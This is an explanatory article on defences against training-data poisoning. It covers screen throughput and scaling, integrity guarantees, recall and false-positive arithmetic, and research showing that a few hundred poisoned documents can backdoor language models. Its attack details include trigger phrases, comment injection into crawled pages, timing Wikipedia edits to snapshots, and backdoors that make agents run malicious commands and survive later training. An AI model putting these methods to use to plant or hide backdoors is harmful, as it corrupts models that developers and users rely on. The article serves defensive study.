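# Speed, scale and integrity in defences against data poisoning

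## What do throughput, scalability and integrity mean in a poisoning defence?

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine-learning model's training data. An attacker adds or alters training examples so that the model trained on them behaves as the attacker wants. Each of these examples, whether a document, an image or an image with its caption, is called a poisoned item. The poison rate is the share of items in the dataset that are poisoned.

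In its taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), the US standards institute NIST dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers misled a program that wrote signatures for detecting computer worms. Around 2016, spammers sent millions of emails to retrain Gmail's spam filter in their favour, and Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than a day. Stale or badly labelled data can also damage a model, but a 2026 legal commentary on Mondaq sensibly keeps the word "poisoning" for deliberate manipulation, because sabotage and carelessness call for different investigations.

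Many defences rely on a screen, which is any procedure that scores training items and removes or flags the suspicious ones before training. A screen for a billion items can spend very little time on each. How much this limit matters depends first on the attacker's goal.

### Three aims, and poison with correct labels

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, sorts poisoning attacks by aim. If a model tells stop signs from speed-limit signs, an attacker who wants general degradation tries to make it fail on signs of every kind. The crudest way is to mislabel training images, which according to NIST may require mislabelling a large share of the dataset. An ordinary accuracy test reveals the damage, so the developer usually notices it, though possibly only after paying for the training run.

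A targeted attack changes the model's answer on a few chosen inputs, such as one stop sign at one junction. A backdoor makes the model misbehave whenever a chosen signal, the trigger, appears in the input. For example, the model might classify every stop sign with a certain sticker on it as a speed limit sign. In a language model, the trigger can be a rare word, a fixed sentence or a style of writing.

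Accuracy tests are close to useless for detecting targeted attacks and backdoors. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning training sets, explains that a targeted attack affects a single input and that clean test data never contain a backdoor's trigger. The defender therefore has to examine the training data or the model itself.

Checking labels will not catch every poisoned item either. In a clean-label attack the poisoned item keeps its correct label, and the attacker changes only the content, often too slightly for a person to notice. Small changes to the pixels of a dog picture can shift what the model learns from it, though the picture still looks like a dog and is still labelled "dog". The method can serve any of the attacker's three aims. NIST considers it a realistic threat because attackers often control examples without controlling labels. Anyone can submit a file to a shared malware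 database, for instance, and antivirus programs then label it. Clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned items to work than backdoors that also change labels. Text for pretraining a language model has no separate labels, so the nearest equivalent to a clean-label item is a poisoned document that is fluent and plausible.

### Where a defender can act

During collection, the defender can see each item's source website, date, uploader and edit history. Some large image datasets are lists of web addresses. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency issued with the FBI and other agencies, including some in Australia, New Zealand and Britain, warns that anyone can buy expired domains on such a list and replace the images. For one dataset, $60 was enough to do this. A collector can respond by accepting an image-caption pair only if it appears on many unrelated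 sites. But the collector cannot see what effect an item will have on a model.

After collecting the data, the defender can screen them before training. A screen has access to the whole dataset, and often to an older model that supplies scores. Some screens look for outliers, and others group similar items and look for a suspicious cluster. Both kinds work better when the attacker controls a fairly large share of the data. One early method, which NIST describes, excludes an item if adding it to the training set makes a model worse. This comes close to measuring what the defender cares about, but it requires a fresh test of a model for every item.

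Robust training changes the learning procedure to limit the influence of a few bad items. The defender can monitor losses and gradients (the changes each item would make to the model) during training and ignore items with extreme losses. The defender can also train several models on separate parts of the data and combine their predictions by vote. These methods require control of the training run, which a company that buys a finished model does not have.

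That company can still inspect the trained model. It has the weights and the model's responses, but usually not the training data. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that defences at this stage also tend to assume a small set of clean examples. One approach searches for a small pattern that pushes any input towards the same wrong answer, which would be a sign of a backdoor. The search generally assumes a fixed trigger, so triggers that vary with the input can defeat it. An advantage of inspection at scale is that the computation it needs depends on the size of the model and hardly at all on the number of training items.

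In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that nearly 60% of the defences work on the finished model and 33% work during training. Less than 5% are hybrids or act before training, the stage where dataset size is the greatest constraint.

### Throughput and scalability

Throughput is the number of items a screen handles per second on stated hardware. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a realistic figure. Its screen for fine-tuning data takes 20 to 50 milliseconds to score each item on Nvidia H800 GPUs. The screen runs the item forwards and backwards through a 7-billion-parameter language model, takes the gradient at the output layer, and measures how evenly the gradient spreads over its main directions. In the paper's tests, the gradients of poisoned items spread more evenly than those of clean ones.

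At 0.03 seconds per item, one GPU screens about 33 items a second. It would take a little over 8 hours to screen a million items and about 347 days to screen a billion. Screening a billion is expensive but feasible, because the items do not depend on one another and a thousand GPUs could finish in a little over 8 hours.

Scalability is how a defence's computation and error rates change as the dataset grows. GradSentry's computation grows in proportion to the data. Many other screens compare items with each other, and comparing every pair among N items takes N(N − 1)/2 comparisons. That is about 5 × 10^11 for a million items and 5 × 10^17 for a billion, so a thousand times more data requires about a million times more comparisons.

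Suppose a GPU makes a billion comparisons per second, an invented but plausible speed. The pairwise method then finishes a million items in about 8 minutes, some 60 times faster than the screen that takes 0.03 seconds per item. On a billion items, the pairwise method needs about 16 years. Its throughput drops from 2,000 items a second to 2, while the screen still processes 33. The two methods are equally fast at around 60 million items. Someone who chose by throughput on a million items would therefore pick the slower method for a billion.

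Published timings often come from datasets too small to reveal quadratic growth in compute. Zhao and colleagues compared their screen, GradSentry, with GraCeFul, a rival that clusters gradients and whose compute may include a term in N². On 5,000 question-and-answer items, GradSentry took 145 to 167 seconds and GraCeFul took 262 to 379. That is a real advantage, but 5,000 items make only 12.5 million pairs, and no training set in the study was larger. The case for GradSentry at a much larger scale rests on a formula for its compute, which is sound but covers only compute.

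The formula leaves out errors, but scalability depends on them too, because a screen can stay fast as the data grow and still become less accurate. GradSentry sets its cut-off by plotting all the scores and finding the valley between a clean peak and a poisoned peak. With a few hundred poisoned items among a billion, there would probably be no second peak, and the method would fall back on a fixed cut-off of 0.7. But the best cut-off in the experiments ranged from around 0.70 for some language models to around 0.80 for others.

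### Three senses of integrity

An integrity guarantee is a statement of what an attacker cannot have done to the data or the model, and under what conditions. Authors use "integrity" for at least three different guarantees.

Cryptographic integrity means that the bytes are unchanged since some earlier moment. A defender can check this quickly and with almost no error by comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from the file. Semantic integrity means that the content is harmless, for example that a caption fits its picture, code does what its comments say, and a document will not teach the model something an attacker planted. No known computation can verify this for arbitrary content. Certified integrity means that a model's prediction comes with a certificate, a proof that the prediction cannot change if at most a stated number of training items are poisoned.

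The NSA guidance borrows a definition of data integrity from the US intelligence community that combines two ideas: the degree to which data deserve trust, given their origin and history, and the narrower condition that nobody has unexpectedly changed them in transit. Writers on attacks also call targeted and backdoor poisoning "integrity violations" to distinguish them from general degradation.

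Data can have integrity in the cryptographic sense but not in the semantic sense, as Wikipedia's snapshots show. Wikipedia publishes a snapshot of its pages twice a month, at predictable times, and many developers train on the snapshots. An attacker can edit a page shortly before the snapshot, too late for volunteers to revert the change. The NSA guidance cites an estimate that attackers could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. If the publisher then computes a hash of the snapshot, everyone who downloads it can confirm that the file is exactly what the publisher released, even though it contains the poisoned edits. Conversely, a harmless photograph fails the hash check if it has been resized.

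Semantic checks at scale mostly look at something easier than meaning. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied Poison Fountain, a service that feeds deliberately faulty text and code to AI companies' crawlers, in *Anti-AI in the Wild*. They manually annotated its code samples and found that 66.5% contained invented facts, misused programming interfaces or broken logic. When they ran the samples through the public filters used to build the StarCoder2 code dataset, 93.6% passed, compared with 95.0% of real code from GitHub. Another kind of tool generates rambling pages to trap crawlers, and adding a full stop to the end of each paragraph raised the pass rate of those pages from 16.4% to 91.9%. Filters like these were meant for quality control, so it would be unfair to call them failed poison detectors, but a developer who cites them as evidence that the data are safe is relying on how the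 data are formatted.

Unlike both, a certificate allows for poison in the dataset and bounds its effect. A certified prediction can still be wrong for reasons unrelated to poisoning, and the proof doesn't cover more than the stated number of poisoned items.

### Measuring errors

Most screens come with no proof, and their value depends on how often they err. Suppose a dataset of a million items contains 1,000 poisoned ones, and a screen produces these counts:

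| | Poisoned | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is the share of poisoned items that the screen catches, here 900 of 1,000, or 90%. The 100 it misses are the surviving poison. The false positive rate is the share of clean items that it flags, 9,990 of 999,000, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are poisoned, 900 of 10,890, or about 8%. Overall accuracy would be a poor summary, because a screen that flagged nothing would classify 99.9% of the items correctly.

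Precision depends heavily on the poison rate. If 10% of the same million items were poisoned, a screen with the same recall and false positive rate would have a precision of 91%. The GradSentry experiments, among others, use 10% by default, so a paper's precision figure may be a poor guide to precision on a web-scale dataset with far less poison.

A screen can also reach high recall easily if it is allowed to discard enough clean data. In one of Zhao and colleagues' tests, an older clustering method, CUBE, caught all 500 poisoned items in a set of 5,000. Judging by the published scores, it also discarded about 2,000 clean items. For this reason *TraceGuard* (2026), a paper on filtering multimodal data, reports recall and false positive rate together, averaging 98.4% and 5.4% over 19 poisoned datasets. Those are strong figures for a small collection, but a 5.4% false positive rate applied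 to a billion items would remove about 54 million clean ones.

Recall and the false positive rate both depend on the cut-off score above which a screen flags an item. AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate at every cut-off, measures performance without choosing a single cut-off. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned item scores above a randomly chosen clean one, as Google's *Machine Learning Crash Course* explains. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. AUC can mislead when poison is rare. A detector that ranks every poisoned item above 99% of the clean items and below the remaining 1% has an AUC of 0.99, yet it catches no poison until it has flagged 1% of the clean data, which is about 10 million items in a billion-item dataset.

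Two further measures apply to the trained model. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted, and clean accuracy is its accuracy on ordinary inputs. In one GradSentry test, a backdoor triggered by rare words worked on 99.45% of triggered questions without data screening and on none after screening, while clean accuracy fell from 63.25% to 62.35%.

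A defence's recall does not directly determine whether an attack succeeds. In another of those tests, GraCeFul left 39 of 340 poisoned items in place and the backdoor still never fired. Remaining poisoned items are not safe to tolerate in general, though, and a percentage is a poor way to report them. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that whether a backdoor takes hold depends mainly on the number of poisoned items and much less on their share of the data.

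## How many poisoned items can a screen miss?

If a backdoor takes hold once enough poisoned items reach the model, a developer needs a rough idea of how many a screen can miss before that happens. The best evidence on this is still *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, by Alexandra Souly of the UK AI Security Institute and colleagues at Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

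### 250 documents at every size

Souly and colleagues trained language models from scratch at four sizes: 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens (word pieces) per parameter, a common rule for using compute efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each set, and ran each of the 24 combinations with three random seeds, for 72 models in all.

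The poisoned documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. This backdoor is nearly harmless, but researchers can measure it during pretraining, before a model has learned to follow instructions. The measure was perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant the output had visibly broken down.

With 250 poisoned documents the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.0035% for the 600-million-parameter model, so the poison rate differed about twentyfold with no clear difference in the result. With 500 documents, models of all sizes also acquired the backdoor at about the same point in training, after seeing a similar number of poisoned documents. One explanation is that larger models learn more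 from each example, which would offset the extra clean text.

Another set of experiments, which used less compute, tested a different behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger. The team resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters and published intermediate states. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned documents the model had been trained on. It also made little difference whether the poison arrived a quarter of the way through pretraining or almost at the end. The one exception was that each poisoned document was less effective when many appeared in the same training step. The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data.

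The same held for fine-tuning. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse, and raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the amount of poison needed. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the German backdoor passed 80% success with 50 to 90 poisoned examples at all three dataset sizes tested, from 1,000 to 100,000. The learning rate mattered more, with 20 poisoned examples enough at the highest setting and 90 needed at the lowest.

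In these fine-tuning results, the number of poisoned examples needed is "near-constant" because it still grows slightly with dataset size. The team fitted formulas to the data and found that it grows roughly as log log n, where n is the dataset size. By the GPT-3.5-turbo formula, going from a thousand examples to a billion would add about 11 poisoned examples. That extrapolates far beyond the data, and the researchers warn that small changes to the inputs can produce a different equation. The formula fitted to the pretraining results does not include dataset size.

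### From a tolerated number to a required recall

Suppose an attacker inserts M poisoned items and the developer can tolerate T survivors. A screen with recall r leaves (1 − r)M of them in place. Keeping that at or below T requires

r ≥ 1 − T/M.

The gibberish experiments suggest T = 100, since attacks with 100 documents failed and attacks with 250 worked. The true threshold is somewhere in between, but the team ran no tests there.

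Other behaviours need more poison. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter agent 161 times to see how many poisoned examples it takes to implant a malicious tool call that appears only when the system date reaches a chosen year. The runs used 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, whatever their share of the data, and installation became common from about 1,000. This is a useful replication in a new setting, though the clean data varied only fourfold. The table shows the recall needed for T = 100 and for T = 700, which is a little under the *SilentCall* threshold.

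| Poisoned items inserted (M) | Recall needed if T = 100 | Recall needed if T = 700 |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 60% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 30% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 93% |
| 100,000 | 99.9% | 99.3% |

The right column depends on what the attacker is trying to implant, which the developer usually does not know, so the cautious choice is the smallest T that any relevant experiment supports. Even that threshold is soft, because near the boundary in the SilentCall runs, the outcome depended on the random seed. Four runs with identical data ended with training losses within 0.007 of each other, but the backdoor's success rate ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

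The formula also treats recall as a guaranteed fraction, but it is an average. If a screen catches each of 1,000 items independently with probability 90%, it will miss more than 100 about half the time. To be reasonably confident of missing fewer than 100, the screen needs a recall of about 92%. The independence assumption is optimistic, because one attacker's items tend to resemble each other. A screen that catches all poison of nine kinds and none of a tenth has an average recall of 90% across the ten kinds, but a recall of zero against an attacker who uses the tenth.

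By the same formula, an attacker needs more than T/(1 − r) items to succeed. A recall of 90% multiplies the number needed by 10, and 99% multiplies it by 100. Whether that stops an attacker depends on how much poison they can place. Someone who can poison 1,000 web pages might not manage 100,000. But if attackers could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia's text before a snapshot, they would control about 0.27% of Dolma, an open pretraining dataset, according to an estimate quoted by Souly and colleagues. The same share of a 260-billion-token corpus is over 400,000 documents of the length used in the gibberish experiments. The recall needed for T = 100 would then be about 99.98%. Poisoned text often passes the ordinary quality filters for web data, but not every edit would reach the corpus, so this is close to a worst case. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) similarly judge, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining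 Poisoning*, that filters need "near-perfect recall".

### What a 1% false positive rate means for a billion documents

In a corpus of a billion clean documents and 1,000 poisoned ones, a screen with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate would flag 900 poisoned documents and 10 million clean ones. Its precision would be 900 / 10,000,900, or about 0.009%, so roughly one in 11,000 flagged documents would be poisoned.

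A flag is at least as likely to be right as wrong only if the screen flags no more clean documents than poisoned ones. That requires a false positive rate of at most 900 / 1,000,000,000, or 9 × 10⁻⁷, which is about 11,000 times lower than 1%.

In 2000, Stefan Axelsson described this problem in intrusion detection as the base-rate fallacy. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, considered a network receiving 2.5 terabytes a day, a volume reported in 2011. A detector that wrongly flags 0.37% of packets, a good rate by the standards of the literature, would produce about 440,000 false alarms an hour on that network. An analyst can examine about 12 alerts an hour, so the network would need nearly 37,000 analysts on every shift.

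At the same 12 documents an hour, one person would need about 830,000 hours, or over 400 working years, to check the 10 million flagged documents. At the even-odds false positive rate, the screen would flag only 1,800 documents, which would take 150 hours to check.

The high poison rates of most test sets hide this problem. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured the effect on real financial data. Their detector looked for sudden moves in stock-index futures and took them to be scheduled economic announcements. They ran it on three sets of candidate times and checked the results against official calendars. When all the candidates were real announcements, none of the detections were false. When 82% were real, 9% of the detections were false. When about 10% were real, 82% were false. Someone who validated the detector on the first two sets would have expected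 a precision of about 95% on the third, but it was 18%. The standard formula for precision, given the share of real events, the recall and the false positive rate, predicted 17.7%.

So recall and the false positive rate carry over from a test set to a large corpus better than precision does, though not perfectly. By Huang and colleagues' counts, the detector's recall was 90% on one set and about two-thirds on the other two.

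### The budget is what makes size matter

The expression for surviving poison, (1 − r)M, does not include the size of the corpus. A screen with 90% recall leaves 100 of 1,000 poisoned documents in place whether the corpus holds a million documents or a trillion. The common claim that screening gets less protective as data grow therefore holds only if the developer's budget doesn't grow with the corpus.

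Suppose a developer has C GPU-seconds to screen N documents, and reviewers can look at B wrongly flagged documents. Each document then gets C/N GPU-seconds, and the false positive rate can be at most B/N. Both limits shrink in proportion to 1/N, while the number of documents an attacker needs stays at a few hundred or a few thousand. A developer who has to use a weaker screen or a stricter cut-off as a result loses recall.

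This can happen quickly. Suppose the scores of clean documents follow a bell curve, and those of poisoned documents follow a curve of the same width centred 3.6 standard deviations higher. Reviewers can handle 10,000 false alarms, and the attacker has inserted 1,000 documents.

| Documents (N) | False positive rate the reviewers can handle | Recall | Surviving poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1% | 90% | 100 |
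| 10 million | 0.1% | 70% | 300 |
| 100 million | 0.01% | 46% | 540 |
| 1 billion | 0.001% | 26% | 740 |

Every row uses the same screen, which takes the same time per document, and only the cut-off changes. With T = 100, the developer of the million-document corpus is borderline safe, while the developer of the billion-document corpus is far from safe. Real scores are rarely this tidy. Web text has a long tail of strange but harmless documents, which would probably make the results in the lower rows worse.

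The premise of a fixed budget seems sound for human review, since nobody hires a thousand times more reviewers for a corpus a thousand times larger. I think it is weak for compute, because the compute needed for training grows faster than the compute needed for screening.

 

Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, and developers increase both together. Screening compute grows only with the number of tokens if the screen uses a model of fixed size. Hu and colleagues pretrained a 4-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens in 4.5 days on 16 GPUs, or 72 GPU-days. At an average of 1,000 tokens each, that is 100 million documents. The gradient screen GradSentry takes 0.03 seconds per document, so it would need about 35 GPU-days to screen them. That is about half the compute of the training run, which few developers would devote to screening.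 But with ten times the parameters and ten times the data, training would take about 7,200 GPU-days and screening about 350, or 5%. Developers with larger corpora who spend less time on each document are therefore usually doing so by choice.

### Discarding instead of reviewing

The review limit also disappears if the developer drops every flagged document without reviewing it. Precision then stops mattering, because a false positive only removes a clean document, and a large corpus has plenty of those. Dropping the 10 million clean documents in the earlier example leaves 990 million.

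This reverses part of the argument about size. With the bell curves above, a developer willing to discard 10% of the clean data gets a recall of 99%, so 10 of the 1,000 poisoned documents survive. Discarding 30% raises recall to 99.9% and leaves one. Discarding 10% of a billion documents still leaves 900 million, and in one image experiment discarding a tenth of the data did no harm. A team with 5,000 carefully written fine-tuning examples can spare much less of its data. Developers who discard flagged documents can tolerate a roughly constant false positive rate as the corpus grows, rather than one that shrinks as 1/N.

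The weakness of this approach is that false positives are not random. Screens flag unusual items, so the losses would concentrate in rare languages, odd formats and specialist material. A model trained on the remaining data could have good average benchmark scores while losing its ability in those areas. A developer who discards heavily should read a sample of the discarded items, which takes only a few hours.

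### When the share of poison matters

Everything so far concerns backdoors. An attacker who wants to make a model worse in general faces different arithmetic. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, pretrained pairs of models that differed only in whether random corruption had replaced part of the training tokens, and compared their perplexity on clean text. The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed a power law in the poison rate ε:

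Δ ≈ C·ε^a.

Here the damage depends on ε, the poisoned share of the corpus. If an attacker can insert only a fixed number of documents, ε and the damage both fall as the corpus grows. With a = 1, ten times more clean data would mean a tenth of the harm. In the recall formula, the tolerated number T becomes the tolerated rate times N. T therefore grows with the corpus, so a screen with the same recall protects a larger corpus better.

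The exponent a was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and length of training. The researchers prove that if the training objective varied smoothly with the poison rate, a would generally equal 2, so the relationship must be less smooth. They explain this with a simplified regression model in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the signal. Training on such data effectively cuts off the extremes. A loose cut-off keeps more of the clean signal but gives poison more influence, and the best compromise produces a fractional exponent. A developer who discards outliers faces the same trade-off.

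The simplified model has two regimes with different exponents. When each feature of the data has many clean examples, they outweigh the poison that affects it, but when each has only a few, a single poisoned example can dominate a feature. For one setting of the model, the exponents are 1 and 0.5. With an exponent of 0.5, cutting the poison rate a hundredfold reduces the damage only tenfold.

A backdoor looks like an extreme case of scarcity, though this comparison is an inference that Halder and colleagues do not make. Clean documents do not contain the trigger, so even a large number of them gives the model no example of the right behaviour after it. Random corruption, by contrast, competes with clean text on everything the model learns. This would explain why a backdoor's success depends on the number of poisoned documents, while the effect of random corruption depends on their share of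 the data. The evidence for the rate law comes from higher poison rates than backdoor studies use, and the researchers leave the behaviour at very small rates to further experiments.

Adding clean data can make a backdoor more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 5,000 lists of numbers. Another copy of the model, instructed to answer in German, had written the lists in response to requests containing the name "Michael". The lists contained no German, and training on them alone never made the model answer in German. After the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists from requests without that name, the model answered in German on 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael, and never on the control prompts. Training on the poisoned lists alone for just as long still produced no German, so the extra training steps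 did not explain the change.

Their explanation is that when every example has both the number task and the name, the data doesn't show which of the two goes with the German-speaking source, and training favours the task. The clean lists have the task without the name, so the name becomes the distinguishing feature. Unrelated instruction data did not have this effect on its own and weakened it when mixed in.

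In a second experiment, 600 poisoned examples mixed with 20,000 matching clean ones made a model adopt a nineteenth-century persona in over 70% of its responses to the trigger. With 100 poisoned examples in a dataset of the same total size, the rate was 7.7%. So there is still a tolerated number T, but it can fall when the corpus contains a lot of similar clean material. A developer who tests a suspicious batch by fine-tuning a model on that batch alone could conclude that it is harmless, then create the backdoor by mixing it with clean data.

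The SilentCall experiments fit this pattern. When clean examples were at least as numerous as poisoned ones, the backdoor fired on at most 2% of trigger-free prompts in 31 of 36 backdoored models. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, this was true of only 7 of 27. The clean data did not stop the backdoors from forming, but kept them hidden by making them fire less often without the trigger.

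### Does the backdoor survive later training?

A model continues training after it has seen the last poisoned item. If this later training removes most backdoors, developers can tolerate more surviving poison than the numbers above suggest.

Reassuringly, further training can weaken a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues kept training the poisoned Pythia models on clean text, the backdoor weakened slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. When they put all the poison at the start of fine-tuning, enough clean examples afterwards brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero. They also imitated safety training against the German backdoor by teaching the model to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%, and similar training nearly eliminated it in Pythia. This was a favourable test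 because the examples countered the exact behaviour that had been implanted, which a real developer would seldom know.

In a less reassuring result from 2026, Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token pretraining corpus to make an agent run a malicious command. They then put models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters through supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, all on clean data. They counted the attack as successful on a prompt if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command. With the more effective of two triggers, the attack on the 4-billion-parameter model succeeded on 92.0% of prompts after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Before fine-tuning, the rate was only 30% because the model had not yet learned the conversation format used in the tests, so a developer who checked for the backdoor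 straight after pretraining would have underestimated it.

Success also rose with model size, from 13% to 52% to 93%, with the same amount of poison. This fits the idea that larger models learn more from each example, so a T measured on small models may not be safe for large ones.

The same study's results at lower poison rates give the developer some support. With the weaker trigger, the final agent scored 20% at a 0.1% poison rate and 1.4% at 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents. These are single runs, and the results at the lowest rates were noisy. The score at 0.01% was 0.8%, lower than at 0.0005% despite twenty times more poison. The corpus stayed the same size, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the count from that of the rate. But it suggests that a complex action that must survive post-training needs far more than 250 documents to become reliable.

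Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, studied coding agents built on a model that already had a backdoor when the developer received it. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced the backdoor's success from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7% in models of 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning then left it at 7%, 20% and 8%, changes too small to mean much with 100 test cases per model. In a second test on the largest model, success rose from 6% to 12%. The attacker controlled the model's weights, which is a stronger position than placing documents on the web. When the attacker prepared the 7-billion-parameter model for later training, the backdoor still had 76% success at the end.

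No pretraining experiment described here goes beyond 13 billion parameters, and the simplest backdoors have the lowest thresholds. If an agent runs commands, its developer can also accept only a much lower attack success rate than the 80% or 90% at which researchers declare an attack successful. A backdoor that fires on 1.4% of prompts is a failure by the researchers' standard, but an attacker who can expose thousands of deployed agents to the trigger needs only a few to respond.

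## What does a screen lose when it is made faster?

Developers usually choose a faster screen even when they could run a slow one on every document. They score documents on features that are quick to compute, run the slow check on only part of the data, or replace an exact calculation with an approximate one. Each shortcut leaves some property of a document unchecked, and an attacker who knows which property can use it to hide the poison.

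### Surface features

The fastest filters measure simple features, such as a document's length, its ratio of symbols to words, or its number of repeated lines. Slightly slower ones use fastText, a small classifier that scores a text by its words and short word sequences and largely ignores how they fit together. Developers use these filters for quality control, so any protection they provide against poisoning is incidental.

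Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, measured that protection against text that an attacker posts as comments on other people's web pages. They posted nothing on real sites. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies 97% of the documents available for the open training corpus Dolma 3, and found comments on 3.4% of them. In the stored copies they replaced comments with their own text, mostly short question-and-answer pairs, and ran the pages through the extraction and filtering tools behind Dolma 3. The share of pages that would carry inserted text into the corpus is a product of three probabilities:

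0.034 (the page has comments) × 0.719 (the comment survives text extraction) × 0.055 (the page passes the filters) ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

The last factor combines three filters. Rules about length, symbols and repetition kept 28.8% of the pages, an English-language check kept 40.4% of those, and a fastText quality classifier kept 47.1% of the pages that passed both.

If removal counts as a flag, these filters have a recall of 94.5% but a false positive rate of 92.8%, since only 7.2% of pages with their original comments got through. The filters barely distinguish poison from ordinary text. A developer who wants a corpus of a fixed size replaces the discarded pages by crawling more, and some of the new pages will be poisoned too. The protection therefore depends on the ratio of the two survival rates, 5.5% for poisoned pages and 7.2% for pages with their original comments, which lowers the poison's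 share of comment-bearing pages by about a quarter. Graf and colleagues did not find the difference between the two rates significant.

These screens miss inserted comments mainly because they score whole pages, and a comment of about 40 words has little effect on the score of a long page. In one test, a language model rewrote the comments over several rounds, using feedback on which ones had survived. Survival did not rise significantly, probably because the wording hardly mattered rather than because the screens resisted the attack. A page with a comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia passed with a quality score nearly 300 times the threshold.

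The 0.13% figure is probably too high for a lone attacker. The researchers found that fewer than a quarter of the pages with comments had forms that accept posts without an account, and spam protection would stop some posts to those forms. But an attacker who chose pages carefully would do better than the average. The study also covers only one filtering pipeline, and a developer can't assume that its result applies to another. When Zhang and colleagues ran the deliberately faulty text from Poison Fountain through three public text pipelines, 0.1%, 13.0% and 50.8% of it survived.

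Inserted comments that reach the corpus can affect a model, at least before fine-tuning. Graf and colleagues trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that contained comments favouring one company over a rival. When the comments made up 0.001% of the tokens, the largest model preferred the favoured company in 63.7% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. Fine-tuning on clean data shrank the gap from 11 points to about 2.

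Learned quality classifiers use more of the content than simple rules do, but they also take shortcuts. A large language model is too expensive to grade a whole web corpus, so developers have it grade a sample and train a small classifier to predict its grades. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) tests three of these classifiers, each with 110 million parameters and a 512-token window. Unless the developer splits up longer documents, the classifiers process only about the first 400 words of each.

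In one experiment, a language model restructured 100,000 web documents in the style of Wikipedia while keeping their information. Average scores rose for all three classifiers. At a common cut-off, between 5% and 7% of the restyled documents passed although their originals had scored well below it. An attacker could gain the same advantage, because changing a document's style need not change what a model learns from it. Part of the error comes from the large model that the small classifiers were trained to imitate, which already scored too generously. On 100 documents chosen for their large score changes, human graders gave scores 0.77 points lower on average than the large model did, on a scale from 0 to 5.

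A quality filter can concentrate unwanted documents. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of French and English language models, describes a test in which the models' developers hid benchmark questions in a large collection of documents and ranked everything with a popular fastText classifier. The questions ranked so high that keeping only the top 5% of documents would make them about 20 times more common in the training data. A filter would concentrate poison in the same way if the poison resembled the text its classifier favours, although the developers did not test this. Their own classifier did not have this problem, so careful design can avoid it.

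Scoring units smaller than whole documents would help catch inserted fragments. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), a study of removing medical knowledge from training data, only about 23% of documents contained no medical tokens, and only about half the tokens were medical in documents that a document-level classifier labelled as medical. A filter that accepts or rejects whole documents must therefore either discard much non-medical text or let much medical text through. It faces the same choice with a poisoned comment under a harmless article.

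Some remedies would need little computation because they use a page's structure and history rather than a large model. Graf and colleagues suggest filtering comments separately from the main text, giving less weight to pages that anyone can post on, and comparing copies of the same page from different crawls to find text that has newly appeared. A crude design choice can also block a route of attack completely. The researchers examined over a million advertising slots in Common Crawl pages and found no text adverts, because adverts load through scripts that the crawler does not run. Buying adverts would therefore not poison this data.

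### Cascades

A cascade runs a cheap screen over everything and a costly one over only what the cheap one flagged. If the first stage takes c₁ seconds per item and flags a share f of the items, and the second takes c₂ seconds, the average time per item is

c₁ + f·c₂.

If the first stage of a cascade has recall r₁ and the second catches a share r₂ of the poisoned items that reach it, the total recall is r₁ × r₂. Since r₂ is at most 1, the total can never exceed r₁.

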